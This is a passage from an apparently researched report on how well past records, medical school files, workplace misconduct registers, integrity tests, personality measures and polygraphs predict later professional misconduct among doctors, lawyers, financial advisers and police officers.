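|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional behaviour on file | 92 | 90 |
| Nothing serious on file | 143 | 379 |

The odds of having a bad file were 92 to 143, or 0.64, among disciplined doctors and 90 to 379, or 0.24, among the controls. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 2.7, which rose to 3.0 when the researchers adjusted for specialty, sex, admission test scores and failed courses.

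A medical school can't work out a particular student's risk of discipline from an odds ratio of 3 alone. In the table, 92 of the 182 doctors with a bad file faced discipline, but that proportion of about half depends on the researchers having picked two controls for each disciplined doctor. With ten controls each, it would have been about 17%, and the odds ratio would have been the same.

The study supports the claim that students with bad files are about three times as likely to face discipline later, but it doesn't show how large that risk is. LeBlanc (2007) overstates a related criticism in *Early Evidence of Unprofessional Behavior Found in Medical Student Records*, arguing that the study shows only that disciplined doctors are more likely to have bad files, and that concluding anything about the students' risk of discipline would be a logical fallacy. The odds ratio is the same in either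 direction, and for a rare event it is close to the ratio of the two risks.

The earlier study's figures allow a rough estimate of how often criticised students were later disciplined. About 1.1% of UCSF's graduates had been disciplined. If 38% of them and 19% of the other graduates had serious criticism on file, then about 1,216 graduates had such a file and 27 of those were disciplined. That is 2.2%, compared with 0.8% of graduates without one. The true risk over a career is higher, because the count covers only one state's board over eleven years. Even so, the great majority of students whom teachers criticised went on to have clean records. The paper acknowledges this, and suggests that a false alarm would do a student little harm unless the school came to treat them as a "problem student".

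### What the teachers had noticed

In the 2005 study, Papadakis and colleagues sorted the remarks into eight kinds of behaviour, two of which predicted discipline independently of the rest. One was irresponsibility, such as not turning up reliably to clinic or not following up on a patient's care. The other was a poor capacity for self-improvement, which covered students who argued or could not take criticism.

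Students with one or two remarks about irresponsibility had no higher risk of discipline than anyone else after adjustment, but for those with three or more, the odds ratio was 8.5. That figure depends on 20 disciplined doctors and only four controls, and its plausible range is 1.8 to 40. Three or more remarks about poor self-improvement had an odds ratio of 3.1.

Remarks about bad relations with patients and their families were only slightly more common among the disciplined doctors, and the difference could have been due to chance. Low admission test scores and failed courses in the first two years raised the risk of discipline a little, as low grades did for lawyers.

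Papadakis and colleagues also calculated that unprofessional behaviour accounted for 26% of the later discipline. They multiplied the share of disciplined doctors with a bad file, 39.1%, by (3 − 1)/3. The result is the proportion of cases that would not have happened without the behaviour, assuming that the behaviour causes the discipline. That is a large assumption, because something else, such as an untreated addiction, could explain both. The other 61% of the disciplined doctors had nothing serious on file, so a school that dealt perfectly with every student its teachers complained about would still have missed most of the doctors who were later disciplined.

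In 2008 the same researchers studied internal medicine residents, newly qualified doctors training in American hospitals. *Sex differences in medico-legal action against doctors*, a systematic review, classes this as a cohort study. A cohort study follows a whole group and counts who gets into trouble, so it can measure risk directly. According to Levin, residents whose supervisors gave them low marks for professionalism had nearly twice the usual chance of later discipline, as did those who did badly in the specialty's certification exam. But most of the low-scoring residents were never disciplined, and the researchers called poor behaviour in residency "a weak signal for the rare event of disciplinary action".

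### British studies

The GMC commissioned its own case-control study, described in its *Risk factors at medical school for subsequent professional misconduct*. Janet Yates and David James of the University of Nottingham compared the student records of 59 doctors who had been through GMC misconduct proceedings with those of 236 who had not. The doctors had graduated from eight medical schools. Fierce Healthcare's *Study IDs risk factors for bad physician behavior* reports odds ratios of 9.8 for being male, 5.7 for academic difficulties and 4.28 for coming from a lower social class. Yates and James called the findings preliminary and warned that most doctors with these risk factors would never come before a GMC panel. The American study of 2005 had found no difference between men and women, so a strong association in a study of 59 disciplined doctors may not hold elsewhere. Class raises the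 same problem as student debt in Connecticut, since it may affect where doctors work and who complains about them, and no regulator could fairly use it.

In Britain too, doctors who did badly in postgraduate exams were more likely to receive a GMC sanction later. *Fitness to practise sanctions in UK doctors are predicted by poor performance* (Wakeford, Ludka and colleagues, 2018) matched sanctions to exam results, using those of 27,561 doctors for one exam alone.

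Other British researchers have asked whether a test could identify risky applicants before they enter medical school. A situational judgement test describes a dilemma, such as a fellow student's dishonesty, and asks the candidate to rate possible responses. *Situational judgement test performance and subsequent misconduct in medical students* (Tiffin, Sanger and colleagues, 2022) covers 6,910 students at 36 British medical schools who had sat such a test when applying in 2013. Only two schools gave the score any weight that year, so low scorers got in too, and the researchers could see how they behaved. The schools later took disciplinary action against 210 of the students, or 3%.

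Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the test had 20% lower odds of disciplinary action. Tiffin and colleagues considered this a reason to use the test, but showed that it would achieve little alone. If schools refused everyone in the lowest of the four score bands, they would turn away about ten applicants who would have behaved well for each one who would not. That estimate includes simulated outcomes for people who never got into medical school. The test scored 0.58 at distinguishing students who would behave well from those who would not, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The study measured trouble at medical school, a few years after the test, which should be easier to predict than trouble in a career.

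Sahota, Tiffin and colleagues (2025), in *Situational judgement testing at different stages of undergraduate medical training*, compared three tests that 705 Nottingham students took at different points. The national admission test did not significantly predict whether staff or students would report a lapse in a student's professional behaviour. A second-year test did, and each standard deviation increase in score was associated with 36% lower odds of a report. The researchers concluded that such tests work best during training and are less useful for selection.

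There are two reasons to doubt that conclusion. The Nottingham estimate for the admission test, 15% lower odds, is close to the 20% in the national study. With only about 65 students reported for lapses, the researchers could easily have missed an effect that small. They also counted lapses from any point in medical school, so some probably happened before the second-year test. Students who had already been in trouble might have done badly on a test about professional conduct for that reason, which would make the test look more predictive than it was. *PREview scores and applicant conduct indicators*, a study of an American judgement test, describes the wider evidence as modest and dependent on context.

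Paton and colleagues (2018) used a different measure, the problems that graduating students declare when they register with the GMC. In *Predictors of fitness to practise declarations in UK medical undergraduates*, they reported that white students and British nationals were more likely to declare misconduct, and that personality scores made too little difference to be worth using in selection. But these students may just have been more willing to own up to misconduct.

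### Teachers' reports and applicants' own accounts

The medical researchers call their association strong, while Levin, Zozula and Siegelman call the predictive power of the bar's data extremely low. An obvious explanation is that medical teachers watched their students for years on wards, doing something close to the job under pressure, whereas bar examiners had a form that applicants had filled in about themselves.

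Much of the difference, though, comes from how the researchers reported their results. The doctors' studies use odds ratios, which don't reflect how rare discipline is, and the lawyers' study uses percentage points, which look tiny when the starting risk is 2.4%. The Connecticut researchers sampled in much the same way as Papadakis and colleagues, taking all the disciplined lawyers and some of the others, so the table below can put both sets of results on the same scale. It uses the raw percentages and assumes that 2.4% of each profession will eventually face discipline.

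| Warning sign | Odds ratio | Share of offenders who had it | False positives per offender caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers: overdue credit accounts | 4.0 | 24% | 12 |
| Lawyers: criminal conviction | 2.8 | 6% | 15 |
| Lawyers: suspended driving licence | 2.6 | 13% | 17 |
| Doctors: unprofessional behaviour on file | 2.7 | 39% | 20 |
| Doctors: three or more remarks about irresponsibility | 10.8 | 9% | 4 |

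By this comparison, an ordinary bad report from medical school is no better a warning of later discipline than an overdue credit card. A larger share of future offenders have a bad report, but only because bad reports are far more common among students. A record of repeated irresponsibility is a much stronger warning, though more than nine in ten future offenders don't have one.

The raw figures make the lawyers' form look slightly more predictive than it is. When the Connecticut researchers allowed for other items, the odds ratio for overdue accounts fell to roughly 2.2, and the effect of a conviction became too small to distinguish from chance. The doctors' odds ratio held up after adjustment. Papadakis and colleagues also compared each disciplined doctor with people from the same school and year, so differences between schools cannot explain their result as they might explain Connecticut's.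 Their finding is therefore more trustworthy, though not much larger.

There is some evidence that self-reporting makes the lawyers' data worse. No applicant's file in the Connecticut study mentioned discipline for academic misconduct, although 40% to 60% of undergraduates in surveys from that period admitted cheating. Levin heard a former law school dean say he had never reported a student's misconduct to the bar. Connecticut mostly took applicants' word about convictions but could check debts and driving offences against outside records, and those were the items that still predicted discipline after adjustment. This is consistent with self-reporting weakening the data, but only about eight of the disciplined lawyers had reported a conviction, so an effect would have been hard to detect even with perfect records.

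Tiffin and colleagues happened to test self-reporting directly. Among British students graduating in 2019 and 2020, schools had reported 575 disciplinary events to the GMC, and the students declared only 48% of them when they registered. Students may have omitted some events innocently, since agreement between the two sets of reports ranged from almost none at some schools to nearly complete at others, which suggests confusion about what to declare. Schools also left out events, reporting only 69% of the 400 that students declared.

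If applicants omitted things at random, examiners would catch fewer people, but the odds ratio would barely change. The same is true if offenders are missed at random. The ratio shrinks only if applicants who hide things are also more likely to offend. That seems plausible, but neither the Connecticut nor the British data can show it.

The residency study is the best evidence against giving teachers' observation too much credit. Supervisors saw residents treating patients every day, in conditions much closer to independent practice than medical school, so their ratings should have predicted discipline better than the old student files did. They predicted it slightly worse. Poor ratings went with nearly twice the risk of later discipline, while bad student files went with three times the risk. Study design and the way researchers report risk seem to explain most of the contrast between the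 professions. Close observation probably does help with the few students whom several teachers independently find unreliable.

*What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards require applicants to report any discipline during medical school and let the board verify it, and cites the bar as a model. Connecticut's experience suggests that asking applicants about discipline matters less than whether schools keep honest records and pass them on.

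Better studies are possible. Levin proposes that states that collect applicants' fingerprints or criminal records, such as California, Florida and Texas, compare complete criminal histories with later discipline, controlling for type of practice. Pennsylvania could do the same, because it asks directly about expunged offences. For doctors, the UK Medical Education Database already holds admission test scores and schools' disciplinary reports for whole year groups. Linking those records to GMC sanctions twenty years later would show the risk for each kind of student directly, without the need for controls.

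## Whether past misconduct at work predicts more of it

Bar examiners and medical schools judge people before they have done the job. Employers and regulators can also look at how people behave once they are working, and for some American occupations they hold records on tens or hundreds of thousands of workers. These records can show how often people who have misbehaved at work do so again.

### Financial advisers

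The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which Congress authorised to oversee brokers, publishes their job histories and disciplinary records in a database called BrokerCheck. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) collected the records of all 1.2 million financial advisers registered with FINRA between 2005 and 2015. They counted six of the 23 kinds of disclosure as misconduct, including customer disputes that ended in a settlement or an award, final regulatory sanctions and criminal offences. They left out personal bankruptcies and complaints that were still open or had failed.

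By this definition, about 7% of advisers had misconduct on their record, and about 0.6% had a new case in any given year. The median settlement was $40,000 and the mean about $550,000, so a small number of large settlements made up most of the money paid.

Of the currently registered advisers with a record, 27% had more than one case. If misconduct were spread randomly among advisers, the figure would be about 2%. This gap is weak evidence about the advisers themselves, because some deal with vulnerable customers all day and others never meet a client. So Egan and colleagues also compared advisers at the same firm, in the same county and in the same year. Those with a past case were 2.4 percentage points more likely than the others to add a new one that year. The average adviser's chance of a new case is 0.6% a year, so those with a past case were about five times as likely as average to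 have a new one.

The risk of another case falls with time. In the year after a case, 11% of advisers had another, compared with about 4% in the fifth year and 1.5% in the ninth. Some of the early repeat cases may be late complaints about the same scheme, but that is unlikely to explain the ninth-year figure, which is still two and a half times the average.

A misconduct record predicts further misconduct much better than anything on a bar application does. In Connecticut, refusing every applicant with an overdue credit account would have wrongly excluded about 12 people for each one correctly excluded. If FINRA had barred every adviser after a first misconduct case, it would have excluded fewer than three who have not offended again for each one who has. Dershowitz's objection to penalising people for what they might do is also weaker for these advisers, because they have already done something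 wrong.

Even so, it isn't obvious that FINRA should bar every adviser with past misconduct. With a 27% chance of another offence, a ban does more good than harm only if the loss to someone who would have behaved is less than about 37% of the harm a repeat offender does. If that harm equals the median settlement, the threshold is about $15,000, much less than most people would lose by giving up a career. If it equals the mean settlement, the threshold is about $200,000. The case for a ban therefore depends heavily on a few very large frauds. A ban also wouldn't prevent most misconduct, since the yearly rates imply that advisers with clean records commit about two-thirds of new offences.

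*Financial Gatekeepers and Investor Protection* (Law and Mills, 2019) examined criminal records from before people became advisers, which are closer to what bar examiners see. An earlier version, Law's *Do Financial Gatekeepers Under-Protect Investors?*, put the share of advisers with such a record at 2.3%. These advisers were 32% more likely than others to receive customer complaints, and their complaints were 63% more likely to involve a settlement above $100,000. According to Law and Mills, their clients did not get better returns or lower fees in exchange.

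A 32% increase is much smaller than the fivefold difference for misconduct on the job. In Connecticut, lawyers with a conviction had about a 45% higher risk of discipline, but the study had too few convictions to rule out chance. The advisers' data suggest that the link between old convictions and later misconduct is real but weak. The link may be somewhat stronger than these figures indicate, because firms presumably turned away the applicants with the worst records.

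### Police officers

Florida keeps employment records on every police officer in the state, including whether an officer resigned or was fired. Grunwald and Rappaport's *The Wandering Officer* used these records to follow 98,000 full-time officers at almost 500 agencies over thirty years. It focused on officers who were fired by one agency and then hired by another. In an average year, about 1,100 such officers were working in Florida, or 3% of the total.

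The table shows what happened in officers' next jobs. The last column counts complaints to the state licensing body about violations of its "moral character" rules, which cover conduct such as excessive force and false statements in court.

| Officer's history at hiring | Dismissal from the new job | Dismissal for misconduct | Complaints per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced, no past dismissal | 8.7% | 6.6% | 0.07 |
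| Dismissal from the last job | 18.4% | 13.8% | 0.13 |
| Dismissal from an earlier job | 14.7% | 11.1% | 0.12 |
| New to policing | 10.5% | 7.2% | 0.08 |

Officers dismissed from their last job were about twice as likely to be dismissed from the next one as experienced officers with no dismissals. The gap hardly changed when Grunwald and Rappaport compared each rehired officer only with officers hired within 50 miles and 90 days of that hire. It existed even though about 81% of dismissed officers never got another full-time police job in Florida, and the agencies that hired the rest presumably thought they were promising.

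Connecticut bans its police agencies from hiring dismissed officers, and Grunwald and Rappaport suggest that other states could consider doing the same. Florida agencies hired 1,969 officers straight after a dismissal and went on to dismiss about 360 of them. If they had hired newcomers instead, they would probably have dismissed about 205. So a ban would have avoided about 155 dismissals by turning away about 1,600 officers who did not lose the new job, or roughly ten for each dismissal avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the conduct behind those 155 dismissals. A police officer can do a great deal of harm, and many misbehave without losing their jobs.

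Grunwald and Rappaport also looked for factors that predicted which dismissed officers were safe to hire. Age, education, earlier complaints and the new agency's hiring standards made no reliable difference. Officers did somewhat better if they had held another job since the dismissal and left it voluntarily, though this was not significant in every version of the analysis. Those who came from or moved to smaller agencies were also slightly less likely to lose the new job.

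*Good Cop, Bad Cop* (Rozema and Schanzenbach, 2019) used complaints instead of dismissals, drawing on about 50,000 allegations by members of the public against Chicago police. It scored each officer on the allegations from 2002 to 2008, adjusting for the officer's district, age and experience, then checked whether the scores predicted civil rights lawsuits from 2009 to 2014.

Among the 80% of officers with the lowest scores, an officer with a moderate number of complaints was no more likely to end up in a lawsuit than one with none. The risk rose steeply among the worst 5%, and the worst 1% accounted for almost five times the usual number of payouts. Officer Jason Van Dyke was in the worst 3% before he shot the teenager Laquan McDonald.

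But about 360 officers were in the worst 3%, and most of them never did anything comparable. Rozema and Schanzenbach estimated that replacing the worst 120 officers with average ones would have saved the city just over $6 million in six years. Chicago was paying out nearly $50 million a year, so the saving would have been about 2%. Another study based on the Chicago complaints database, listed in the Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, concluded that removing predictably bad officers would probably not reduce complaints much, and mainly recommended designing early-warning systems to deter misconduct.

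### Malpractice claims against doctors

Egan and colleagues contrast advisers with doctors and conclude that malpractice claims are mostly due to chance. About 1% of American doctors face malpractice claims each year, close to the misconduct rate among advisers, but more than half face one eventually. Grunwald and Rappaport cite two legal scholars, Michelle Mello and Troyen Brennan, who also thought claims too random to reveal much about a doctor's quality.

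The figures don't support that conclusion very well. At a rate of 1% a year, only 35% of doctors would face a claim over a 35-year career, even if no doctor faced two. The two numbers must measure different things, perhaps paid claims in one case and all lawsuits in the other. Claims can also be common and still be concentrated among a few doctors. David Studdert and colleagues found that a small minority of doctors accounted for a large share of paid malpractice claims in the United States, and Marie Bismark and colleagues found the same pattern in patients' complaints in Australia. Comparisons between doctors have to account for specialty, though, because surgeons face more lawsuits than psychiatrists however careful they are.

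### The person, the post or closer scrutiny

The cause of repeated misconduct is unclear in all these records. Someone with repeated complaints may behave badly anywhere, or may have a job in which anyone would attract complaints. Supervisors may also watch people more closely after catching them once, and so catch them again. An employer gains most from turning down a repeat offender if that person would have behaved badly in the new job too.

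Rozema and Schanzenbach tested this by studying officers who moved between police districts. They estimated each officer's complaint rate from periods well away from the move, then used it to predict how the officer would compare with those already in the new district. Each predicted difference of one complaint went with an actual difference of 0.98, which would be unlikely if the old district had been causing the complaints. An officer who liked aggressive street work could have sought it out in both places, so this test can't fully separate the person from the post. But the worst 1% of officers also had about four times the average number of allegations about off-duty behaviour, including drunk driving and domestic violence, which are hard to attribute to a police district.

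In Florida, dismissed officers tended to move to smaller and poorer agencies, but the type of agency explained only a little of the effect of a recent dismissal. Adjusting for an agency's size, budget and local crime rate reduced the effect by 10% to 15%, and comparing officers within the same agency reduced it by a similar amount.

Closer scrutiny is harder to rule out as an explanation. A police chief who knows about a new officer's past may react more quickly to the officer's next mistake. Monitoring probably inflated the discipline rate of conditionally admitted lawyers in Florida in this way. For police officers, Grunwald and Rappaport had a good check, because the state opens about a third of complaints itself, for instance after an arrest or a newspaper report. Recently dismissed officers were about twice as likely to receive these complaints too. In their fourth to seventh years at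 the new agency, when any special attention had probably worn off, they were still more likely than others to lose their jobs, although the gap was smaller.

There is less evidence on scrutiny for advisers. Customers bring about half of the misconduct cases, and many probably never look at an adviser's record, so closer monitoring by the firm would not explain their complaints. But a firm might settle more readily when the adviser has a history of misconduct, which would turn a doubtful complaint into a recorded case.

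Individual differences seem to explain most repeat misconduct among police officers and a good part of it among advisers. But the tendency can change. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2023), in *Does Discipline Decrease Police Misconduct?*, found that Chicago officers behaved better after the city upheld an allegation against them. They found no sign that this was because the officers had moved to desk jobs or stopped making an effort. The falling risk among advisers fits with this, although some of the fall must be due to the worst advisers leaving the industry.

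### Colleagues and employers

Almost one in five advisers at the brokerage Oppenheimer had a misconduct record, compared with about one in 36 at USAA Financial Advisors. Hiring explains some of this difference. About 48% of advisers leave their firm within a year of a misconduct case, compared with 19% of other advisers. Of those who leave after misconduct, 44% have a new job in the industry within a year, slightly below the 52% for advisers who leave with no recent misconduct. The firms that hire them tend to pay less and employ more people with misconduct records, and they are less likely to dismiss an adviser for new misconduct.

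This sorting makes it hard to tell whether bad firms corrupt their staff or attract people who were already dishonest. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was about 40% more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record. They describe this as a correlation, and the cause could run in either direction. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham, whom they cite, give more direct evidence of influence. They traced fraud through brokers' career networks and found that it spread from one firm to another.

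A 2010 meta-analysis of studies of unethical decisions at work, by Jennifer Kish-Gephart and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. As Levin summarises it, these decisions depend on the individual, the moral issue and the organisation. She adds that lawyers take many of their ideas of acceptable conduct from the lawyers around them, and that office size and clients' demands also affect their behaviour. These workplace influences aren't known when someone applies to the bar, but an employer knows many of them and can change some, by moving someone to a different team or replacing a manager.

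### What a shared register can do

A register lets a new employer see misconduct that a previous employer knew about. Employers, regulators and courts add to it throughout a person's career, and most entries concern conduct at work. Bar applicants, by contrast, report on themselves once, before they start practising law.

Tim Loehmann's case shows what can happen when a police department doesn't check a recruit's record. The police department in Independence, Ohio, let him resign after supervisors concluded that he could not make good decisions under stress. About a year later, Cleveland's police hired him without reading his file, and he later shot and killed Tamir Rice, who was twelve.

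The National Decertification Index, a database that American police forces share, would not have helped, because it lists officers whose state licence a regulator has withdrawn, and Loehmann had only resigned. When Grunwald and Rappaport wrote in 2020, five states and the District of Columbia had no power to withdraw a police licence, and another twenty could do so only after a criminal conviction. As far as they could tell, Florida had not withdrawn the licence of any of the dismissed officers in their study before another agency hired them, so even a complete index would have had no Florida entry for any of them at that point. They recommend a national register, modelled on the National Practitioner Data Bank for doctors, that covers at least every dismissal for misconduct and probably every departure.

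A register can also fail because it covers only one regulator. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2022), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and the Persistence of Financial Misconduct*, pointed out that many financial advisers can choose to work under state insurance regulators, who are less strict than federal ones. This gives an adviser with a bad record a reason to switch. Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson (2025) combined the records of brokers, investment advisers and insurance sellers in one database. In a draft of that study (Honigsberg, Hu and Jackson, 2024), more than 40% of the advisers were registered with more than one regulator. PIABA, an association of lawyers who represent investors, complains in its report *BrokerCheck* that FINRA's public reports leave out information that state regulators will provide on request. These lawyers have an interest in fuller records, but their claim would be easy to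 check.

However, employers sometimes hire people even when records of their misconduct are available. BrokerCheck is free and public, yet 44% of advisers who leave a firm after misconduct are back in the industry within a year. In Texas, a regional drugs task force hired an officer named Tom Coleman after a background check revealed past discipline problems. His uncorroborated testimony helped convict most of the roughly fifty people he accused of selling drugs in the town of Tulia. The governor later pardoned them.

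Some employers may hire people with records of misconduct because they have no better candidates. Grunwald and Rappaport add that experienced police officers cost less than recruits, because most Florida agencies pay to train recruits, and that agencies rarely bear the full cost of the harm their officers do. Brokerages can also make money from customers who never look up their adviser. So a register of misconduct probably works best when employers would have to pay for a bad hire, or when a regulator can forbid the hire.

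Chicago's investigators upheld only 2.4% of the public's allegations against officers, and they dropped more than half because the person complaining would not sign a sworn statement. Rozema and Schanzenbach found that the unsworn allegations predicted lawsuits just as well as the sworn ones. A register limited to proven misconduct would therefore lose most of the useful information, but one that included every allegation would follow innocent people from job to job. The study also found that allegations had no predictive value for most officers and a lot for a few. This suggests that an employer could partly solve the problem by ignoring all but the very highest counts, after allowing for the kind of work each person did.

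## Tests of honesty and personality

A register of misconduct doesn't help an employer screen newcomers or people whose misconduct nobody has noticed. The employer could try to measure their honesty directly with a questionnaire or a lie detector. Researchers have tried such tests on hundreds of thousands of people, so there is far more evidence about them than about bar applications, though much of it comes from the companies that sell the tests.

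### Integrity tests

An integrity test is a questionnaire meant to pick out job applicants who are likely to steal, skip work or break rules. *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt, 1992) describes two types. Overt tests ask applicants for their views on dishonesty, and some also ask about past thefts and other offences. Personality-based tests ask about traits such as reliability and hostility, and their purpose is hidden from the applicant.

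In 1993, Ones and colleagues published *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities*, which they had researched for a US defence research centre on personnel security. They pooled 665 correlations between people's test scores and their performance or conduct at work, about three-quarters of them from service industries, especially shops. A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that one predicts the other perfectly. The estimated correlation was .41 for supervisors' ratings of applicants who were later hired, and .47 for counterproductive behaviour, which includes theft, absence, drug use and violence. An influential 1998 review of hiring methods repeated the .41 figure.

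The .41 correlation was .25 before correction. Ones and colleagues raised it to allow for inconsistent ratings by supervisors and for the narrow range of scores left after employers reject low scorers. Such corrections are standard, but they estimate what a study would have found under better conditions.

Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012) got much lower figures in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*. They included only the 104 studies that met professional standards for validating tests, and estimated that integrity test scores had a correlation of .15 with job performance and .32 with counterproductive behaviour. Test publishers had written about half of the studies. The average correlation with job performance was .27 in the publishers' studies and .12 in the rest.

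Publishers have an obvious reason to release their good results and withhold the rest. They may also run better studies, because they know which jobs suit their test, and the gap alone cannot show which explanation is right. The gap also accounts for only part of the fall since 1993, because even the publishers' studies averaged less than the .35 that Ones and colleagues had found before adjusting for the narrow range of scores.

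Van Iddekinge and colleagues attributed the rest to weak studies in the older analysis, which included unpublished reports and even computer printouts from publishers. In a reply to critics, *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012), they reported that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the kinds of study they excluded gave inflated figures, such as correlations of up to .80 in polygraph studies. Harris, Jones and colleagues, a group that included test publishers, objected in *Test Publishers' Perspective* (2012) that the new analysis was too narrow, and stressed that it still linked the tests to misconduct.

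Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, could not determine why the two analyses disagreed. They doubted that different rules for including studies explained the disagreement, but neither analysis gave enough detail for an outsider to check. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, then recalculated the two estimates for job performance as .44 and .18 and averaged them to get .31. The average is reasonable for a table of hiring methods, but if only one analysis is right, the average is wrong.

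For character screening, the figures for misconduct matter more than those for job performance, and they depend heavily on who reports the misconduct. In the 2012 analysis, integrity tests correlated .42 with misconduct that workers admitted to, .15 with misconduct in employers' records and .11 with reports from other people. The .42 is probably partly inflated, because someone willing to admit to petty theft on a test is also willing to admit to it on a survey, so the two answers agree even if the test is poor at identifying who steals. The .15 is probably too low, because employers never find out about most misconduct. The true figure is likely somewhere in between.

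### What the correlation means for one applicant

Suppose one in ten applicants would misbehave in a job, and the employer rejects the lowest-scoring 20%. The table shows the result for three of the 2012 correlations, assuming that test scores and the tendency to misbehave both follow a bell curve.

| How researchers measured misconduct | Correlation | Would misbehave, among the rejected | Would misbehave, among the hired |
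|---|---|---|---|
| Employers' records | .15 | 14% | 9% |
| All measures together | .32 | 19% | 8% |
| Workers' own admissions | .42 | 23% | 7% |

At a validity of .15, the employer rejects 20 applicants out of 100, of whom about three would have misbehaved. Rejecting 20 at random would have caught two. A supermarket chain that hires thousands of people a year might still find this worthwhile, since the tests are cheap and a small drop in theft adds up. But the score is a very weak guide to how any one applicant will behave. Even at .42, more than three-quarters of those rejected would have behaved well.

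The test does no better when the misconduct is rare. If 10 of 10,000 applicants would do serious harm, rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth on a test that correlates .15 with misconduct turns away 2,000 people, including three or four of the ten. This assumes that serious offenders are at the far end of the same scale as people who pilfer or skip shifts, which nobody has shown. Most of the data come from shops, where spying is very rare.

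### Personality

Conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful, reliable and hard-working, is one of the five broad traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. According to Levin, low conscientiousness is the best personality predictor of theft and rule-breaking at work. Ones and colleagues thought that personality-based integrity tests might all measure a broad form of conscientiousness. However, Sackett and colleagues estimate that conscientiousness has a correlation of only .19 with job performance, or .25 when the questions ask specifically about behaviour at work.

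*Moral Character in the Workplace* (Cohen, Panter and colleagues, 2014) examined which other traits matter. In two studies, 1,020 and 494 American workers filled in questionnaires covering more than twenty personality traits, then reported their conduct at work every week for three months. Coworkers of 341 participants also described how those participants behaved.

Cohen and colleagues sorted people into groups with low, average and high moral character using only their personality answers. The low group reported more misconduct over the three months than the other groups, even after adjusting for gender, age, income and whether the employer enforced an ethics code. Coworkers reported the same difference, though it was only marginally significant in the larger study. Workers in the low group also admitted to more bad behaviour in a week than their coworkers noticed in a month, so an employer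 who relies on colleagues' reports will miss most of it.

The traits that best separated the groups included guilt proneness, concern for others, conscientiousness and Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, fairness and modesty. Skill at reasoning about moral dilemmas made little difference, which suggests that an ethics exam would not be a good way to find trustworthy staff.

These results are more credible because the researchers followed people over time and did not rely only on participants' own accounts. But most of the misconduct was minor, such as leaving early, being rude to customers and taking supplies home. Participants chose the coworkers who reported on them, and only about half of those coworkers replied. Men made up 71% of the low group in the first study and 64% in the second, so an employer who screened on these traits would reject far more men than women.

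### The polygraph

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily responses while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner judges from the recording whether the person is lying. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of the evidence by the US National Research Council, distinguishes between questioning people about a known event and screening a workforce. A question about an event, such as "Did you take the file home yesterday?", has a clear true answer. But an employee asked "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" may be unsure whether once saying too much at dinner counts, and could feel deceptive while telling the truth. The reviewers found no agency with clear, stable criteria for judging the answers. Screening applicants adds another problem, because examiners must guess from past drug use, or lies about it, whether someone will spy.

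The reviewers estimated the polygraph's accuracy from 57 studies, all of which concerned specific incidents, usually mock crimes. Only four of these followed the incident with screening-style questions. The reviewers found one field study of screening job applicants, and it was flawed. They concluded that the polygraph could tell lies from truth about a specific incident at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection", and they expected it to be less accurate in screening.

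In their best-known example, 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, take a test with an accuracy score of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance. They considered that score higher than the evidence justified. Examiners can set a low threshold for failing, to catch most of the spies, or a high one, to avoid failing innocent employees.

| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
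| Low | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| High | 2 | 39 | 8 |

With the low threshold, one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. With the high one, it is about one in 20, but eight of the ten spies pass. Neither is accurate enough to justify dismissing anyone, and the reviewers concluded that the polygraph was too inaccurate to rely on for screening federal employees. They advised that a failed test should lead at most to further investigation. Doctors use imperfect screening tests this way, but they usually have a more accurate test to follow up with, and there is no such test for spies.

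Errors may also be more common for some people than others. The National Research Council cited evidence that truthful people may react as liars are expected to if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others believe they are guilty.

The reviewers still thought the polygraph could be useful in other ways. Whether or not it is accurate, people who believe it works may confess during the test, choose not to apply, or decide against breaking the rules. But the same belief can lead managers to relax other precautions because everyone has passed.

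In 2006 the Energy Department, whose laboratories were a focus of the review, stopped using polygraphs to screen people without a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. American law generally bars private employers from using polygraphs, but employees of government contractors often have to go through the government's own screening, IT World Canada reported.

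### Whether honesty is a stable trait

All these tests assume that people have a fairly constant level of honesty. Psychologists have argued about this since the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May studied the morals of American schoolchildren. They first tested what children knew about morality, in *Testing the Knowledge of Right and Wrong*, and then gave about 11,000 of them chances to cheat, lie and steal.

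In one experiment, Hartshorne and May gave pupils a test, secretly copied their papers and handed them back for the pupils to mark themselves. The researchers then compared the two versions to see who had changed their answers. In other tests, children could peek during a puzzle, exaggerate their results in an athletic contest or pocket coins. A child who cheated in one setting often behaved honestly in another, and the average correlation between different kinds of honest behaviour was only .23. Hartshorne and May concluded that children learn to be honest in particular situations and have no general trait of honesty.

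Later "situationists" extended this to adults. In 1968 the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that personality measures rarely correlate much above .30 with behaviour in a particular situation, and the philosopher John Doris later used such findings to question whether people have characters in the traditional sense. If the situationists are right, a bar committee that infers bad character from an old shoplifting charge is making a basic mistake. In 1985 Deborah Rhode accused courts and bar examiners of ignoring research on how inconsistent moral behaviour is.

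The best reply is statistical. A single act is a poor measure of anyone, much as one exam question is a poor measure of what a student knows, and the psychologist Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that people's behaviour becomes much more consistent when it is averaged over many occasions. If *r* is the correlation between any two single tests, the correlation between the average of *k* tests and the average of another *k* is

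$$R = \frac{k \times r}{1 + (k-1) \times r}$$

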